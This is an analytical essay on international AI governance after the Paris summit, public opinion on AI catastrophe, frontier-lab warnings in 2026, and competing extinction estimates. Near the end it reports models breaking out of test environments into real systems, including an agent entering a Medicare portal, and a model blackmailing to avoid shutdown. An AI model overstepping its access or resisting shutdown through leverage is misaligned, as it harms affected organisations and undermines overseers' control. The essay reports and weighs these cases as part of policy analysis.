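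The report did lose American support. The first edition named the US Department of Commerce. The United States commented on drafts of the second but declined to put its name to it, and gave no public reason. This is a bigger loss than a poor slot on the programme in Paris, because the project depends on a shared understanding among governments.

The report may have gained influence elsewhere. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants in the Brookings discussion said that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law. The speakers were anonymous, and Chinese lawmakers may have taken such general categories from other sources, so this is only weak evidence of the report's influence.

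### The UN and the next summits

After Paris, the blogger TheZvi wrote in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* that the hope of coordination through the summits was "over". He was right in that no later summit has made catastrophic risk its main subject. But governments still meet to discuss it, and the most important new forum is at the UN.

UN members had agreed in 2024 to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The Paris signatories only reaffirmed this, so the summit deserves little credit for either. Bengio and Ressa chair the panel, which has 40 experts from 37 countries, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute Bengio founded. In their first report, released on 1 July 2026, the experts found that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI can do. They noted that the length of software task an AI agent can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while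 methods of reliable control lagged behind. They left out military AI and made no policy recommendations, for fear of politicising the evidence.

Governments discussed the findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN members could take part, and people came from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Safe and trustworthy AI was one of four themes, and human oversight was part of another. The UN dialogue was therefore broader than Bletchley and more concerned with safety than Paris or New Delhi.

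The consultations beforehand, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, help to explain why summit declarations have been so thin. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning helping countries acquire the skills and infrastructure for AI. Most of the other groups put safety first. French and Indian hosts who emphasised access were therefore responding to something many governments wanted, and changing the host would not be enough to bring back the Bletchley agenda.

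The UN forum may also be short-lived. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the dialogue has only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The next AI summit follows in Geneva on 21 and 22 June. BAKOM, the Swiss government's communications office, lists two priorities for it in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026): the opportunities of AI and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". That wording is close to Ng's, since it concerns how people use AI more than how developers build it. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, has spoken of threats from surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions, which are also mainly matters of use.

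The Geneva summit could still become more ambitious. In *Parldigi direkt*, a column by a Swiss member of parliament, Andrey (2026) argued in November that the summit must not end with just a nice group photo. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, so the series will at least continue.

### Rival groupings

According to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, the United States and Britain declined to sign not only the main Paris statement but also two others, one on protecting workers and one on keeping humans in control of weapons. The New Delhi summit restored the appearance of unity, but the United States and China have each gone on to organise their own partners.

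The American grouping is Pax Silica, an alliance to secure supplies of chips and other materials for AI. It had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, including India, which co-chaired the Paris summit and joined during its own. China has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization. In July, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed the agreement to establish it. Several participants in the Brookings discussion feared that the two groupings would turn AI governance into a contest between blocs. They also doubted that either had much to offer so far, which is some reason not to treat the division as permanent.

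France did not cause the rivalry between the United States and China. Transformer blamed France for failing to help the two countries negotiate, but a new American administration had taken office only three weeks earlier and had little interest in global rules. France had more influence over Britain. A summit statement with definite language on national security would have met the British government's stated objection, and might have persuaded Britain, which started the summits, to sign.

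## Did fear of AI catastrophe lose influence after Paris?

A writer in The Batch declared in February 2025 that "doomsayers have lost influence." The claim was about governments, and it held up fairly well for national governments through 2025. It is harder to judge whether doomsayers lost influence over the public, because extinction warnings do little to make people act and may never have done more. Fear of catastrophe has become much more influential among the people who build the most capable models, and in September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development.

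### Governments in 2025

The withdrawal of the EU's proposed AI liability directive, one of the changes The Batch cited, had little to do with catastrophe. The directive dealt with harms such as a discriminatory hiring system, and the European Commission dropped it because it saw no prospect of agreement. That August, the AI Act's duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models took effect. Those duties cover severe risks, including loss of control.

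The change was clearer in the United States. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, traces it to January 2025, when President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight. In June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which listed more than 90 measures to keep the American lead, largely by building faster and regulating less.

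Washington and London both kept working on severe risks, however. Their renamed institutes continued to test models, and the Action Plan included research on controlling AI systems. The main change was that officials stopped talking about extinction and dropped the idea that such fears should slow the industry. They could still act abruptly when they saw a security threat. In June 2026 the White House banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could bypass the models' cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar notes that it had to use export-control law because no federal law dealt specifically with AI safety.

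By contrast, some American states passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models. California's governor signed one in September 2025, and New York's signed another that December. In a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), legislators who led the drafting of three state laws on frontier AI urged companies to coordinate the pace of development, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

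In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a March 2026 letter in The Batch, Ng complained that "anti-AI propaganda" had shifted to state capitals after failing to win support in Washington. He supported a White House proposal to override state laws that limit AI development.

### The public

In the same letter, Ng himself claimed that fear of AI catastrophe had lost influence. He wrote that "doomsayers" had pushed the extinction argument a couple of years earlier and that "fortunately our community beat it back". As evidence, he cited a large study in which a British group tested messages meant to raise alarm about AI. The extinction message had largely failed, while messages about warfare and the environment worked better.

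Ng does not name the group, but his description fits Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements. The lab's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes plans for experiments with eight conditions each. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a technology entrepreneur's post on the forum LessWrong, gives the main results of the lab's March 2026 trial. The researchers randomised 3,467 British adults, had them read about harms from AI, and measured how willing they were to act. They had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis afterwards.

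Human extinction scored lowest on the lab's index, at 14, compared with 100 for environmental harm, 58 for job losses and 38 for damage to relationships. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people responded more to harms that were already happening. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* reports that the lab also found autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make people see AI as a threat, which fits Ng's remark about warfare.

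The trial supports Ng's claim that extinction is a poor message for campaigners, but it is much weaker evidence that his community reduced the argument's influence. The lab measured willingness to act, and people can believe in a danger but do nothing because it seems remote or hopeless. A single trial also cannot show a decline, because there is no earlier result to compare it with. The index appears to set the most effective message at 100, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people were persuaded.

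A Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries provides better evidence of a decline. According to the LessWrong post, it found that concern about loss of control had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years, although differences in wording or sampling could explain part of the drop. University of Zurich researchers found that headlines about catastrophe still made participants more afraid of one, but that participants worried much more about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses. The headlines did not reduce concern about those problems, which is evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts from them.

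Ng's view of the public is not quite consistent. In another letter, *Why People Don't Trust AI and What To Do About It*, he conceded that "a significant fraction of the public" thinks AI could end the world, and blamed leading companies for exaggerating its power. He also cited a survey by the publicity firm Edelman in which 49% of Americans rejected the growing use of AI and 17% embraced it. In October 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC found that most American adults thought AI was developing too fast. A politician who wants to slow AI down can therefore find support without mentioning extinction. The poll doesn't establish that fear of extinction is the reason for this view, since people may be thinking of jobs, electricity bills or their children.

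### The people who build AI

On 28 July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first and 1,324 by early August, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They argued that no company or country could easily slow down alone.

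They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They wanted these tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and did not ask for an immediate one. The letter, which TheZvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, does not mention extinction.

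Jacob Coxon was far blunter. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. On 8 September he resigned and wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Readers had some reason to take him seriously, because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

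Two of Coxon's former colleagues backed him but kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned.

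On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", warning that within six to 12 months AI could coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access at Anthropic and asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. He also called for common standards among democracies and negotiations with countries such as China.

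In *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, Mok (2026) recounts the replies. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Mok wrote that the posts "almost seem coordinated" because of their timing, but he did not doubt that the concern was real. Agreeing to pace development is a weaker position than Hubinger's. A company head could support it out of concern about cyberattacks alone, and the posts do not show how likely Musk, Altman or Hassabis thought extinction was.

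### How governments responded

On 10 September, Trump was asked whether he had concerns about AI causing human extinction and replied, "No, I don't have any." He was worried about losing the race with China (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). After Amodei's essay, he allowed that "we can put guardrails" but said that negative forces were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The next day he called the warnings a hoax. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need, has also dismissed the risks as overblown.

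The European Commission called for global rules ahead of a meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping of China. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that European governments ruled out a halt and that Chinese state media described the American companies' proposed slowdown as a strategy to contain China. Trump, by contrast, saw it as a plan to help China. In the US Congress, lawmakers had several loose proposals, including a ban on superintelligent AI, but no firm plan.

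The companies did not obviously slow down either. In November ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. By early December Amodei thought a temporary halt might be worth considering if other major countries joined, but he doubted an agreement would last. He preferred measures such as national regulation, controls on chip exports and limits on distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output (EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026)). He called the chances of a joint pause "very low" but added that "we should try", according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026).

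Fear of catastrophe had therefore regained attention among AI industry leaders ten months after the New Delhi summit's declaration omitted it, but it had not led the US government to slow AI down.

### One in ten, or one in ten million

On Bloomberg TV, Ng called the September warnings "much more science fiction than science". In a December 2023 statement to a US Senate forum, which Constantin quotes, he put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century at roughly one in 10 million. Estimates of AI risk cover different events and periods, so they are not directly comparable.

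| Source | Event | Probability | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng, 2023 | AI causes human extinction | About 1 in 10 million | A century |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | The next decade |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2022 | AI advances cause extinction or a similarly severe outcome | 5% (typical answer) | None given |
| Same survey | Losing control of advanced AI causes such an outcome | 10% (typical answer) | None given |

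Ng's estimate of the risk, spread evenly over the century, is about one in 100 million per decade. Hubinger's estimate is at least 10 million times higher, a gap far too large for differences in wording to explain.

People sometimes cite the AI Impacts survey in support of figures like Hubinger's, and Nolan calls its 10% "close" to his. The similarity is partly accidental, because the question set no time limit, so respondents could have had even several centuries in mind, and it included outcomes in which people survive. The survey's answers are also inconsistent. Respondents rated a disaster caused by losing control of AI as more likely than an AI disaster from any cause, which is impossible because the second includes the first. Different groups answered the two questions, which may explain the discrepancy, but it suggests that the numbers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

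Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and people who fear AI are more likely to choose a career in alignment. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade was "not unreasonable". His comment supports the figure from outside the companies, but it is not a separate calculation. Mok objects that even the best experts rely on a seemingly arbitrary percentage over an equally arbitrary period.

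That objection applies to Ng as well, and his number requires much more confidence. If he allowed a one in 1,000 chance that Hubinger's 10% estimate was right, that alone would imply a risk of about one in 10,000, a thousand times his own figure. To keep to one in 10 million, he would have to put that chance at no more than one in a million. Someone can reasonably think that 10% is far too high without being nearly that sure.

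### Who gains from the warnings

Ng has a theory of why people who know AI well would spread unrealistic fears. He told the Senate forum in 2023 that large companies hype fear to obtain rules that "pull up the ladder" against new competitors. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter from October 2024, he listed five incentives:

- Rules can burden competitors, including those who release open models that anyone may download.
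- Investors may pay more for a technology that sounds powerful enough to destroy the world.
- Alarming statements attract attention cheaply.
- A company or legislator can pose as the saviour.
- New rules create customers for businesses that help others comply.

He added that people praised for mild warnings may become more alarmist and then feel bound to stay consistent. In September 2026 he said the industry was again stoking fear to gain publicity and influence regulation. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, likewise accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, and suggested that companies also feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

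Several facts fit this theory. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' letter, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so it was not purely an employee revolt. Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. An antitrust waiver would let the leading companies coordinate, and limits on distillation would hurt rivals that learn from their models. However, Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open models.

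The theory explains the behaviour of individuals less well. Coxon quit his job and accused both his former employers of acting irresponsibly, which does little to promote either. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned earlier in the year with a warning that "the world is in peril", although UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) makes clear that he meant a series of connected crises, not only AI. Hinton has no AI company to protect. Hubinger does work for one, but telling the public that it has no plan for aligning superintelligence is a poor way to promote it just before a share sale. The researchers in the 2022 survey answered before ChatGPT existed and had little to gain.

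Ng could reply that resigning publicly also brings attention, which is on his list. But an explanation is hard to disprove if it covers people who profit from a company, people who leave it and people who never worked there. Constantin's colleagues examined the posts that followed Coxon's and found people imitating one another, but no sign of a coordinated campaign.

Altman's decision to postpone OpenAI's share sale is ambiguous. He said the company had too much safety work to do, and postponing would be a costly choice for someone merely seeking publicity. But Nolan had reported days earlier that the sale was already slipping towards the next year.

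Ng's own interests deserve the same scrutiny, because his teaching and investment businesses benefit from public enthusiasm, light regulation and free access to open models. In his letter on distrust of AI, he proposes more training as one remedy and promises that his company will "lead the charge" in providing it. He is open about some of this, describing himself as strongly in favour of the AI community and open source. If commercial interest were enough to dismiss a warning, it would also be enough to dismiss the reassurances of Ng, of Huang, who sells chips, and of Sacks, who is an investor.

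Motives affect how much weight to give a person's word, but they cannot establish whether the danger is real. In one of Ng's own examples, oil companies spent years spreading fear of nuclear power. Even if they did, the case that nuclear plants are safe depends on records of accidents and pollution, and would be just as strong if the companies had meant well. Ng accepts the general point in his 2024 letter, where he wrote that any particular person's motives are "hard to guess" and that arguments about substance matter most.

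Ng has made such arguments, including one about an Anthropic experiment in which a model threatened with shutdown resorted to blackmail. He objects that skilled researchers had worked hard to corner the model, and that news reports wildly exaggerated how often AI schemes. The breaches of 2026 are harder to explain this way. Some happened during tests of hacking ability, but nobody had asked the models to attack real companies, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal was only looking for a statistic. These incidents are good evidence that models can exceed their instructions in harmful ways, but much weaker evidence for a one in ten chance of extinction, which also depends on how powerful future systems become and whether people could still stop them.
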